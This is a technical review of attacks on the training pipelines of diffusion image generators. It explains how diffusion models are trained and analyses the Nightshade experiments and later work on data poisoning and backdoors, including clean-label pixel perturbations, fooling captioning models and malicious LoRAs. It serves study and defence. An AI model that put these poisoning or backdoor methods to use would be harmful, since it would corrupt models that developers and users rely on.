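# Security of training pipelines for diffusion-based image and multimodal generative models

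## How diffusion models work, how they came to dominate, and how they are trained

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, video or sound by removing noise. During training, the network receives real images with random noise added and learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise until a picture is left. From 2022, diffusion models were the standard way to build text-to-image software.

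A text-to-image diffusion model needs a very large number of captioned images, and developers collect many of them from public web pages. Companies and hobbyists who build on an existing model usually download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) from a sharing site, and users add small files that let the model draw in a new style or draw a new face. Strangers control much of this material. An illustrator who objects to copying can alter pictures before posting them so that a model trained on them learns incorrectly. An attacker can publish a model that works normally unless the prompt contains a certain word, in which case it draws whatever the attacker chose.

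Training pipeline security concerns tampering of this kind at any point between data collection and the release of the finished model. It differs from the better-known problem of users who coax a finished model into making forbidden pictures, because the damage is done before the user types a prompt. Whether a given attack works depends a good deal on what the training procedure computes.

### Adding noise, and learning to predict it

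An image file stores a grey pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, rescale these values to between −1 and 1. They then define a forward process, a chain of 1,000 steps that leaves almost nothing of the image. Each step shrinks the image values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve). The variance of the noise in step t, written β_t, rises linearly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last.

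Training would be slow if the program had to run the whole chain for every image. It can skip the chain, because a sum of independent Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian, and any number of steps collapses into one line. Write α_t for 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t for the product of α_1, α_2 and so on up to α_t. Then

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Here x_0 is the clean image, x_t is the image after t steps, and ε is a fresh set of random draws with mean 0 and variance 1, one for each pixel. The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so the noise grows as the image fades.

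Take one pixel of brightness 204. On the rescaled range its value x_0 is 0.6. Suppose that the random draw ε comes out at −0.5. Under the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues the formula then gives these values:

| Step t | Weight on the pixel, √ᾱ_t | Weight on the noise, √(1−ᾱ_t) | Noised value x_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.947 | 0.321 | 0.408 |
| 500 | 0.280 | 0.960 | −0.312 |
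| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.000 | −0.496 |

In each training step the program picks an image from the dataset, a step number t between 1 and 1,000, and some noise ε. It computes x_t from the formula and passes x_t and t to the network, which returns a prediction of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the weights. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the squared error averaged over images, steps and noise:

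L = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

For the pixel above at step 500, the network receives −0.312 and should output −0.5. If it predicts −0.3, the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A single pixel doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, since −0.312 could also come from a dark pixel with different noise. The network can make better predictions because it receives all the pixels together, and photographs have regularities that noise lacks, such as continuous edges, smooth skies and paired eyes. Everything a diffusion model learns about how faces or dogs look comes from reducing this squared error on the images that somebody put in the dataset.

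In theory, the loss comes from a bound on the probability that the model assigns to the data, and each step has its own weight in it. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights and got much better pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the Fréchet inception distance (FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17. They attribute this to the simplified loss putting less emphasis on images with very little noise, so the network can concentrate on the harder ones.

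Generation runs the chain backwards. The program draws pure noise as x_T, where T is the last step, and then for each t from T down to 1 computes

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t)·(x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t·z

where z is new random noise and σ_t sets its size. The steps are tiny. At step 500, with a perfect prediction of −0.5, the example pixel moves from −0.312 to −0.308 before the new noise goes in. One could rearrange the first formula and solve for the clean pixel in a single jump, but the jump magnifies mistakes. If the predicted noise is off by 0.2, the estimate of the clean pixel is off by 0.07 at step 100 and by 0.68 at step 500, about a third of the whole range from black to white. Small steps let later predictions correct earlier ones. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, a technical history of the field, describes a later sampling method called DDIM that skips many of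 the steps with the same trained network and generates images 10 to 50 times faster.

An attacker could exploit both the loss and the starting noise. The loss has no term for whether a training image is genuine, so the network fits a doctored image as readily as a genuine one. The starting noise is an input to the model, much like a prompt, so someone who controls training could teach the network a special response to noise that contains a particular pattern.

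### Compressed images and written prompts

Running the network on every pixel, hundreds of times per picture, takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann et al., 2021) estimates that training the strongest pixel-based models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, then a common data-centre chip. Producing 50,000 samples took about five days on the newer A100. Most of this computation went into detail that no viewer would notice.

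Their remedy was to split the work into two stages. First they train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder E compresses the image x into a smaller array z = E(x), called the latent, and a decoder D rebuilds the image from z. Then they train a diffusion model on latents, using the same noise formula and loss with z in place of x. To generate a picture, the program denoises a random latent step by step and runs the decoder once at the end. In one common configuration that Shirvani describes, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels (196,608 numbers) becomes a latent of 32 by 32 by 4 (4,096 numbers), so the diffusion model, the compute-heavy part of the system, handles 48 times fewer values.

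Latent diffusion reduces computation but also introduces a weakness. The encoder is a neural network, and small, deliberate changes to a neural network's input can greatly change its output. A picture that looks unaltered to a person may therefore have a quite different latent, which is all the diffusion model receives.

Prompts enter through a text encoder, a component that turns a sentence into an array of numbers with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word). Many systems take theirs from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from image-caption pairs to place a picture and its matching caption close together in one numerical space. The array then reaches the image network through cross-attention layers, which link words to regions of the image. Rombach and colleagues write the operation as

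Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

The queries Q come from the half-denoised image, one for each region. The keys K and values V come from the text, one of each for every token. The layer compares each region's query with each token's key and gets a score, and the softmax function turns a region's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two tokens and scores of 2 and 0, for instance, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The region then receives the values of the tokens, mixed in those proportions. (The number d is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its root keeps the scores in a workable range.)

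With a caption y and a text encoder τ, the training loss becomes

L = E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

and the caption is now part of what the network fits. If enough pictures of dogs arrive with the caption "a cat", the error is smallest when the word "cat" steers the picture towards a dog. How many are enough is an empirical matter, and a good deal of the research on these attacks concerns that number.

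Most text-to-image systems also use a technique called classifier-free guidance. In the version that Shirvani sets out, the program hides the caption from the network at random during training, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. At generation time it computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = (1 + w)·ε_θ(x_t, c) − w·ε_θ(x_t, ∅)

where c is the prompt, ∅ stands for no prompt, and w is the strength. A small w sharpens the picture slightly. A large w gives very crisp images with less variety. Guidance magnifies whatever difference the prompt makes to the prediction, and one would expect that to include a difference that an attacker has trained in.

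### From a 2015 idea to the generators of 2022

The mathematics of diffusion models dates from 2015, when Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed learning to reverse a gradual noising process. The idea received little attention for five years because it produced worse images than generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. GAN images could be very sharp, but training often failed, and a generator could end up producing only a narrow range of images that the discriminator misclassified as real, a failure called mode collapse.

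The 2020 paper by Ho and colleagues raised the standing of diffusion models. Their model's FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10 was slightly better than the 3.26 they list for StyleGAN2, a strong GAN, under the same conditions. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and GANs were still ahead on large and varied datasets.

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) tried to close the gap between diffusion models and GANs. They suspected that GANs were ahead because researchers had spent years refining their architectures, and because GANs could give up variety for realism, which improves the scores. They therefore tuned the design of the diffusion network, mainly by adding more attention layers, and used a separate image classifier to push each denoising step towards the wanted category with adjustable strength. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand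 categories, their models reached an FID of 2.97 at 128 by 128 pixels, 4.59 at 256 and 7.72 at 512. The models matched the best GAN, BigGAN-deep, with as few as 25 runs of the network per image, and their samples covered more of the variety in the data. Dhariwal and Nichol call such scores an imperfect proxy for quality, but with GANs behind on both realism and variety, it was fairly clear that diffusion models were overtaking them.

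Text-to-image systems for the public followed within about a year. According to Shirvani, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 used a CLIP model trained on roughly 650 million image-caption pairs. One network turned the caption into the CLIP vector of a plausible image, and a diffusion model turned that vector into pixels. Google's Imagen had a simpler design. It used the text encoder from T5-XXL, a large language model, generated a 64-by-64-pixel image, and enlarged it to 1,024 by 1,024 with two more diffusion models. On a standard test using MS-COCO captions, DALL-E 2 had an FID of 10.39 and Imagen 7.27. The original DALL-E of 2021, which was not a diffusion model, had scored 17.89.

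Stable Diffusion, which also appeared in 2022, matters most for security. It was a latent diffusion model from the line of work that Rombach and colleagues began, and anyone could download its weights and run them on a good home graphics card. Because of this, hobbyists, companies and academics began to modify and republish it, and attack research has used it heavily.

Diffusion models displaced GANs for several reasons. Predicting noise is an ordinary regression problem with a fixed target, whereas each network in a GAN trains against another network that keeps changing. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), a review of the hardware and software behind image generation, describes the noise-prediction objective as more stable and easier to scale than adversarial training. Diffusion models also cover the variety of their training data better, and cross-attention lets developers attach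 almost any kind of instruction, text or otherwise. Open weights helped the method spread too, though they explain its popularity more than its quality. Diffusion models are slower than GANs because they need tens to hundreds of passes to produce an image instead of one.

### Transformers, video, sound, and the position in late 2026

Early diffusion models used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image through a series of layers and then expands it again. William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced it with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, which processes patches of the latent much as a language model processes words. They found that FID fell steadily as they gave this diffusion transformer, or DiT, more computation. Other developers kept the U-Net for a while and made it bigger. Stable Diffusion XL has 2.6 billion parameters in its U-Net, compared with 860 million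 in the first version of Stable Diffusion, and uses two text encoders to process prompts.

The training objective has shifted too. According to Shirvani, many leading systems now use rectified flow or flow matching. In rectified flow the training program draws a straight line between a noise sample X_0 and a real image X_1 (the numbering runs the other way from the diffusion formulas),

X_t = (1 − t)·X_0 + t·X_1, with t between 0 and 1,

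and the network learns to predict the direction of travel, X_1 − X_0. Straighter paths need fewer steps. In one comparison with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, flow matching reached an FID of 6.35 with 142 runs of the network per sample, and the diffusion objective reached 7.48 with 274. Stability AI scaled up rectified flow with a transformer for Stable Diffusion 3. To someone who wants to tamper with data, the change is a small one. The loss is still a squared error against whatever images and captions the dataset holds, and generation still starts from noise.

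Diffusion soon spread from images to video. According to *KVAE* (2026), the early Video Diffusion Models treated text-to-video as a conditional diffusion problem, and Google's Imagen Video, which still worked on pixels, produced five seconds of high-definition footage at 24 frames per second. Video models then moved to latent diffusion too, and OpenAI announced its Sora video model soon afterwards. In the usual method, described in *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026), an encoder compresses the whole sequence of frames, and the noising and denoising happen on that compressed sequence. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) reports that recent interactive world models, which generate video in response to a user's actions, mostly rely on diffusion transformers. In audio, DiffWave and WaveGrad applied diffusion to speech waveforms in 2020, and latent diffusion models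 for music came later.

Diffusion is no longer the only major approach to image generation. In March 2025 OpenAI switched image generation in ChatGPT from its DALL-E diffusion models to an autoregressive model, which produces an image piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, much as a language model writes text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator as built into GPT-4o and able to draw on everything the model has learned. Some newer systems combine the two approaches, for example by using an autoregressive model to determine the content and layout and a diffusion model to render the pixels.

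It is harder to establish which architectures the largest companies use today. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which covers the product built on GPT Image 2, describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a prompt, but neither it nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* names the architecture. Blog posts contradict one another about OpenAI's models and about Nano Banana, the image models in Google's Gemini family, so they don't support a firm statement about either. The question matters because people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Shirvani notes that companies across the industry are releasing their best image systems as products and publishing fewer technical details.

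This limits what anyone can conclude about those products from published attacks, most of which target open diffusion models. Attacks through training data probably carry over in principle, since an autoregressive generator also learns from images and text. OpenAI describes its data for Images 2.5 in broad terms as a mixture of publicly available internet material, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. An attack that hides its signal in the starting noise would not carry over directly to a purely autoregressive model, because such a model does not start from a noise image.

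### The training pipeline, stage by stage

Work on an image generator begins with a crawler, a program that follows links across the web and records the address of each picture and the text beside it. That text is usually the alt text that site owners write for search engines and blind readers. LAION, a German non-profit, published several such collections. The largest has more than five billion entries, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained on parts of it. LAION distributed addresses and captions but not the pictures, so each developer had to download them from whoever controlled the addresses by then. Researchers have since measured this exposure.

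Developers then filter the data, because most raw web data is unusable. They discard tiny images, duplicates, pornography and pictures with watermarks. Many also use CLIP to score how well each caption matches its picture and drop the pairs with low scores, as LAION did. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports using filters to maintain data quality, reduce personal information and screen out sexual and other harmful content. Developers designed such filters to catch material that is bad by accident or plainly illegal, not material that a careful attacker has made to look good.

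The surviving captions are often poor. An alt text may be a file name or a sales pitch. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI researchers suspected that image generators followed prompts badly because their training captions were inaccurate, so they trained a separate captioning model and used it to rewrite the captions of the training set. Human raters preferred the resulting images. Recaptioning also affects security. It discards any misleading text that an attacker wrote, but it makes the training data depend on the captioning model, which will write a false caption itself if it misreads a doctored picture.

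Training involves at least the autoencoder, the text encoder and the denoising network, which can come from different developers. Rombach and colleagues cite as an advantage of their design that an autoencoder can be trained once and used in many different diffusion models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 took its text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, version 2 used one from the OpenCLIP project, and Stable Diffusion XL uses one from each. Reuse saves money, but a fault in a shared component reaches every model that includes it.

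Training produces a checkpoint, a saved file of the model's weights. Most people start from someone else's checkpoint rather than training a model from scratch. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, such as a few thousand medical images or a dozen photographs of one person. Fine-tuning datasets are small, so each image has more influence on the model.

Full fine-tuning produces another file as large as the original. A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) is a much smaller alternative. Suppose that one layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix W with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, about a million numbers. A LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction to it, so that the layer uses

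W + B·A

where B has 1,024 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,024 columns. Together they hold 16,384 numbers, 64 times fewer than W. Users trade these files by the thousand and often load several at once to combine a style with a character, and researchers have shown that a malicious one can carry hidden behaviour into the model that loads it.

Distribution is the last stage. Developers upload checkpoints and LoRAs to platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai, and other users download and open them. Opening a file can itself be a security risk, because some older checkpoint formats can run code on the user's computer as they load.

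### Poisoning, backdoors, and who is able to carry them out

Data poisoning means putting chosen samples into the training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change may be obvious damage, such as a model that can no longer draw dogs. A backdoor is harder to notice because the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The output the attacker wants the trigger to produce is called the target. A trigger can be a rare word in the prompt, an odd character, or a pattern in the starting noise. A target can be one fixed picture, a brand logo, or a change in the apparent race of the people shown.

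Data poisoning and backdoors overlap, but either can occur without the other. Poisoned data can create a backdoor, but an attacker can also create one by editing the model's weights directly. Much poisoning has no trigger and affects everyone who uses an ordinary word in a prompt.

Researchers also sort poisoned samples by how they would look to a person checking the data. In a dirty-label poison, the caption visibly mismatches the image, as when a photograph of a dog is captioned "a cat". In a clean-label poison, the caption and image look correct together, and the attacker relies on pixel changes too faint to notice or on the choice of otherwise ordinary pictures. Dirty-label samples are easier to make, but a caption-matching filter has a fair chance of removing them, so an attack that depends on them needs either weak filtering or a great many samples.

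What an attacker can do follows mostly from what the attacker controls.

| Under the attacker's control | Typical way to get it | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some web images | Posting pictures, or taking over an abandoned address that a dataset links to | Changing the pixels, and often the text beside them | Any say over filtering, recaptioning or training |
| The captions | Writing alt text, selling labels, or supplying a captioning model | Attaching false words to other people's pictures | Changing the pictures |
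| The training run | Working for the developer, or training models for a client | Changing the data, the loss, the noise and every component | Very little, apart from surviving the client's tests |
| The released file | Uploading a checkpoint, a text encoder or a LoRA | Altering weights after honest training has ended | Making anyone download the file |
| The loading software | Exploiting a flaw in the program that opens the file | Running code on the user's computer | Nothing that depends on the images, which need not change at all |

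An attack that needs only web images would be the most troubling if it worked reliably, because anybody can post a picture and the victim may be a company with no connection to the attacker. It is also the hardest to carry out, since the attacker cannot observe the training run. An attacker who controls the training run can rewrite the loss, so it is much less surprising when an experiment succeeds under that assumption. In practice, this attacker is often the model's publisher, and the victims are the people who download it. A high success rate in one row of the table is therefore weak evidence about any other row. Backdoor papers in particular vary a lot in which row they assume, and this is not always clear from their abstracts.

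### How experiments measure success

The attack success rate is the share of tested outputs that show the effect the attacker wanted. If 90 of 100 images from prompts with the trigger contain the logo, the rate is 90%. Some experimenters judge success with an image classifier, some use a similarity threshold and some ask people, and a lenient standard can raise the rate considerably. Rates from different papers are comparable only if the experimenters judged success in comparable ways.

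Attackers also want the model to seem healthy, so most papers report FID alongside. To compute it, a program runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-V3, an image classifier, and records the numbers that the classifier produces internally for each picture. It then summarises each set by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, a table of how those numbers vary together, and calculates

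FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2·(Σ_r·Σ_g)^½)

with r for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Identical sets give zero. Because FID compares whole collections, it can miss a fault that affects few of the images in them, and a backdoor affects none of them unless the test prompts happen to contain the trigger. A low FID on ordinary prompts shows that the attack did little collateral damage. It is no evidence that a model is clean.

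Dhariwal and Nichol add two measures, precision for realism and recall for variety. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the fraction of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. A model that generates the same realistic dog every time has high precision but very low recall.

A CLIP alignment score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP turns each into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is higher when they point in similar directions. Experimenters take a high score on normal prompts as a sign that the model still follows instructions, and a low score on poisoned prompts as a sign that it no longer does.

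The poisoning rate, the share of training samples that are poisoned, is the usual measure of an attacker's effort. It depends on the size of the dataset. A hundred poisoned images are 10% of a fine-tuning set of 1,000 but 0.0001% of a web dataset of 100 million. Even so low a rate can understate the effect on a particular concept, because only some of the images in a web dataset relate to that concept. If only a few thousand captions in the dataset mention a particular breed of dog, a hundred poisoned images of that breed are a noticeable part of what the model learns about it.

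## Experiments that corrupt one concept: Nightshade

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued in *Nightshade* that an attacker who wants to corrupt only one concept needs far less than the nearly 20% of the training set that earlier poisoning research had led people to expect, because the poisoned images compete only with the clean images of that concept. A few hundred images are a tiny share of a web-scale dataset of hundreds of millions, but they can be a much larger share of the images of one concept.

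In the Nightshade experiments, the attacker can put captioned images where a crawler will find them and can study open models such as Stable Diffusion, but has no access to the victim's training run. Most backdoor research assumes a stronger attacker. A University of Chicago group presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, and later researchers still compare their work to it.

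### Concept sparsity

Shan and colleagues first counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million images chosen for their visual appeal, and treated each noun as a concept. They found what they call concept sparsity: over 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images, or fewer than about 240,000.

A model also learns about a word from captions that use related words, such as "puppy" or "husky" for "dog". A second count therefore included these captions, measuring relatedness by the distance between words in the text encoder's embedding space. Even then, over 92% of the nouns were each linked to less than 0.2% of the images.

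Because of sparsity, attacking one word takes far less effort than attacking the whole model. The attack may still be difficult, because 240,000 pictures are a lot for one person to outweigh.

### Mislabelled pictures

Shan and colleagues first tried a simple dirty-label attack, which pairs images with mismatched captions, such as photographs of cats with captions about dogs. They tested it on 121 concepts, all everyday objects or art styles, and judged the results with a CLIP-based image classifier and human raters.

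The researchers first attacked a small latent diffusion model that they had trained from scratch on a million image-text pairs. The training data contained an average of about 2,260 clean images related to each concept. Adding 500 mislabelled samples made the attack succeed 77% of the time as measured by the classifier and 82% as judged by people. With 1,000 samples, these rates rose to 92% and 98%. The attacker therefore needed samples equal to about 22% to 44% of the clean images related to the concept, but only 0.05% to 0.1% of the whole dataset.

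They then continued training three pretrained models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, each on a mixture of new clean pairs and poison. These models were only slightly harder to corrupt, even though they had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean samples. About 750 mislabelled samples gave a success rate of roughly 85%, and 1,000 raised it above 90%. Rarer concepts were easier to corrupt, and a concept's frequency predicted this better when the count included related words as well as the word itself.

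As with any dirty-label poison, caption-matching filters can remove many of these pairs, and automatic recaptioning corrects them.

### Poison that looks correct

Nightshade, the tool that gave the paper its name, is a clean-label version of the same attack. The attacker starts from a real photograph of a dog, x, with a correct caption. An image generator supplies a typical picture of a cat, which serves as the anchor, a. A program then looks for a small change to the dog photograph, δ, that solves

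minimise D(F(x + δ), F(a)), with the visible size of δ below a limit p

F is the model's image feature extractor (the encoder, in a latent diffusion model), and D is the distance between two sets of features. p is the limit on LPIPS, a score that approximates how different two pictures look to a person. The program computes the distance, works out which tiny change to each pixel would reduce it, applies that change, and repeats until the dog's features are close to the cat's.

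A person still sees a dog with a caption about a dog. But the denoising network receives a latent that resembles a cat's, paired with the word "dog", and learns to associate the two. Automatic captioning doesn't prevent this, because the change doesn't work on the captioning model's separate image encoder, so the new caption still describes a dog.

Much of the gain in strength comes from making the poisoned samples consistent with one another. Natural dog pictures differ in breed, pose and lighting, and their captions may be mostly about something else, such as a beach or a child's birthday. Each sample therefore adjusts the network's weights in a somewhat different direction, and many of the adjustments cancel out. To reduce this variation, Shan and colleagues chose captions whose text-encoder vectors were closest to that of the word they were attacking, and paired them with anchors that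 all showed the same typical target.

For illustration, suppose that a tenth of each clean sample's effect goes into linking "dog" with dogs, while the whole effect of each poisoned sample goes into linking "dog" with cats. Then 100 poisoned samples would balance 1,000 clean ones. The real proportions are unknown and surely differ between words, but in the experiments about 100 optimised samples corrupted a concept in SDXL, while simple mislabelling needed closer to 1,000.

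The corruption also appeared when the word was part of a longer prompt, such as one that placed the animal in a rainforest or asked for a different colour. Separate attacks could also combine. When one attack turned dogs into cats and another turned fantasy art into Impressionism, a prompt for a dog in a fantasy style produced a cat in an Impressionist style.

### Spread to other words, other models and later versions

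An attack on "dog" also damages "puppy", "husky" and "wolf". The text encoder gives related words similar vectors, so the image network cannot easily learn something false about one without applying it to the others. When Shan and colleagues poisoned SDXL with 100 samples per concept, the attack succeeded about 85% of the time on the concept itself, about 75% on its closest neighbours, and about 5% on distant words, some of which was ordinary error. The damage can also reach related concepts that are not synonyms. Poison aimed at "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures of dragons and work in the style of a well-known fantasy illustrator, but prompts for a chair still produced a chair.

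*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), which used poisoned data to make harmless prompts produce unsafe images, found similar side effects. It tested the concepts cat, dog, truck and airplane, and the damage spread even between words most people would consider unrelated. This spread makes an attack harder to hide because users have more chances to notice that something is wrong, but it helps artists who want to discourage scraping.

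The attacker usually won't know which model the victim is training, so Shan and colleagues computed the poison on one of their four models and trained another on it. The success rate fell but stayed above 70% for every pairing. They also continued training a poisoned model on 200,000 more clean samples, and the attack still worked more than 80% of the time. Random clean data contains few pictures of any one concept, so it does little to undo the poisoning of that concept.

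Poisoning 250 concepts at once, with 100 samples for each, raised SDXL's FID from 15.0 to 39.6. The model lost its general ability to draw sensible pictures, even for words that nobody had attacked. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) cites further work on this collapse, known as implosion, which theorists attribute to conflicting links between words and images.

The general breakdown involved far more poisoned images than the attack on a single word. It used 25,000 (250 times 100) alongside roughly 100,000 clean images, so a fifth of the training data was poisoned. Earlier research had suggested an attack would need about that share. Unlike the single-concept attack, the general breakdown, at least as tested, did not overturn that expectation.

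### What the numbers imply for a full-size dataset

The figure of about 100 images is widely quoted, often without the size of the training run. Shan and colleagues updated their pretrained models on only 100,000 clean pairs (50,000 according to an appendix). The word "dog" appears with about 0.1% of images, so around 100 of those pairs would have concerned dogs. An attacker with 100 poisoned images therefore supplied about half of the pairs about dogs in that run, even though poison made up only 0.1% of all the pairs.

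Shan and colleagues also found that poison equal to about 2% of a concept's clean data was enough to corrupt that concept in the small model trained from scratch. The table applies this ratio to larger datasets. Its last column is all extrapolation, because nobody ran these attacks.

| Clean pairs in the dataset | Pairs about "dog", at 0.1% | Poisoned images needed, at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 20 |
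| 100 million | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 600 million | 600,000 | 12,000 |

The estimate of 12,000 could easily be too low. The 2% ratio applies to all clean images with related meanings, and images of puppies, terriers and wolves would raise the total for "dog" well above 0.1%. If the related share were 0.5%, the attacker would need 60,000 images. Some of the poisoned images would also fail to reach the model, because crawlers miss pages and developers discard duplicates and small pictures.

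The 2% ratio could also be too high. The pretrained models had each learned a concept from about 986,000 clean samples, 2% of which is nearly 20,000, yet roughly 100 poisoned images were enough to change the images they generated. Recent training evidently had much more effect than older training, so a company that updates an existing model on a small new crawl may be more exposed than one that retrains from scratch on all its data. Applied to the update data alone, the ratio is too low, because it implies that two poisoned images would ruin "dog", and the experiments needed far more. The ratio seems to describe one small model more than a general law.

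*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports fine-tuning experiments on language models with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 clean examples. In all of them, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80%. If image models behaved the same way, the 12,000 would fall to near the original 100. The comparison is weak, though, because that work planted backdoors. A backdoor trigger is normally a phrase that doesn't appear in clean data, so no clean examples counteract the poison. When Nightshade targets an ordinary concept such as "dog", every correctly captioned photograph of a dog counteracts it. The number of poisoned samples needed might therefore be nearly constant for an invented word but grow with the dataset for an everyday one.

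The closest experiment to a full-scale test used a different type of model. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes training a CLIP-type model on 400 million image-text pairs, of which 1,000 images (0.00025%) were poisoned. The attack changed how the model classified one chosen picture 60% of the time. This shows that size alone does not make a dataset safe, although misclassifying one picture is a far smaller effect than redefining a common word.

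By these figures, one person could not corrupt a common word in a large dataset, but a well-organised group perhaps could. Rarer words would take fewer poisoned images. At the same 2% ratio, an attacker would need about 100 to corrupt the name of a character or artist if that name and closely related terms appear with 5,000 images.

### Later tests on newer models

Two years later, part of the same Chicago group published *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 13 well-known image generators and found that, since DALL-E 3, every developer that documents its captions has produced them with a vision-language model, which takes in a picture and writes text about it. They therefore attacked the captioner. Their method makes faint changes to a picture of, say, a statue until the captioner describes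 it as a cat. The developer's own software then pairs the picture with the wrong caption.

Changes of at most 16 steps out of 255 per pixel fooled three open captioning models 71% to 73% of the time on one image collection and 89% to 93% on another. When three image generators were fine-tuned on the resulting image-caption pairs, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% on SDXL and 99% on FLUX, a newer generator built on a diffusion transformer. Plain mislabelling did about as well on the larger models, with 93% on SDXL and 100% on FLUX. The newer architecture evidently gave no protection. An adapted version of the attack also fooled commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft more than 73% of the time, although the attacker could not inspect either model.

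These high success rates come from heavily poisoned data. Wu and colleagues attacked 25 concepts at once with 125 samples each, so a quarter of the 12,500 fine-tuning pairs were poisoned. They also used only pictures that the captioner had already mislabeled. If the captioner mislabeled 72% of an attacker's pictures, the attacker would have to publish about 174 to get 125 wrong captions. Their success measure is also lenient. It counts any image that the classifier does not assign to the right concept, which includes 9% of images from a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1.

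A run with Stable Diffusion 1.5 is more informative about scale. Wu and colleagues trained this model from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poisoned samples for each of the 25 concepts (about 2.5% of the data), and reached 97%. They trained only one such model because each takes around ten days on a data-centre chip, which also explains why nobody in academia has tested anything close to 600 million pairs.

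An independent group, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), ran Nightshade as a baseline in *The Alignment Illusion*, which mainly studies a different attack, on the stage where developers tune a model to human preferences. They measured how often a word in the prompt brought in a chosen feature, such as baldness for "CEO" or strawberries for "fruit". With Nightshade, the feature appeared in 44% to 91% of images from SDXL, depending on the goal, and in 52% to 94% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Clean models showed the feature in 0% to 27% of images.

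This supports the claim that poisoned training data can steer newer models, but it adapts the original method rather than strictly repeating it. Adding glasses to pictures of old people is probably easier than replacing dogs with cats. Duan and colleagues also describe poisoning this stage of training with images that directly contain the target feature, whereas the original method hides it in the pixels.

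| Experiment | Poisoned samples | Share of the training run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, one concept, SDXL | About 100 | 0.1% | About 85% success |
| Shan and colleagues, 250 concepts, SDXL | 25,000 | 20% | FID from 15.0 to 39.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, 25 concepts, three fine-tuned models | 3,125 | 25% | 94% to 99% success |
| Wu and colleagues, 25 concepts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch | 12,500 | 2.5% | 97% success |
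| Duan and colleagues, Nightshade baseline, two models | Several hundred | 2% | 44% to 94% success |

In the newer work, Wu and colleagues write that clean-label poison computed for one model probably has little effect on others, because the attacker has to know the victim's feature space. But the original transfer tests, from largely the same people, found success rates above 70%. Those measurements should count for more than a general expectation, though both could be right about different models. Newer generators such as FLUX use different autoencoders from those of 2022, and none of these results shows that pixel changes computed on an old encoder work on a new one.

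The results also conflict on whether poison survives further training. Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that prompts about a joker produced Donald Trump, then tuned it on clean preference data, and the effect steadily faded. Shan and colleagues had found that poison survived training on 200,000 clean samples. The results probably differ because the preference tuning used many joker prompts and so corrected the poisoned word, which a random sample of web images would rarely do. Preference tuning is now common. Every generator in the survey by Duan and colleagues with a public technical report since August 2025 uses it. But a developer who doesn't know which word is poisoned has no reason to focus the tuning on it.

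Hobbyists have been sceptical for longer. *Glaze and the Effectiveness of Anti-AI Methods for Diffusion Models* (2024), a user article on Hugging Face, asserts that Nightshade images did not harm LoRA training, but it gives no measurements.

### The argument for poison as a deterrent

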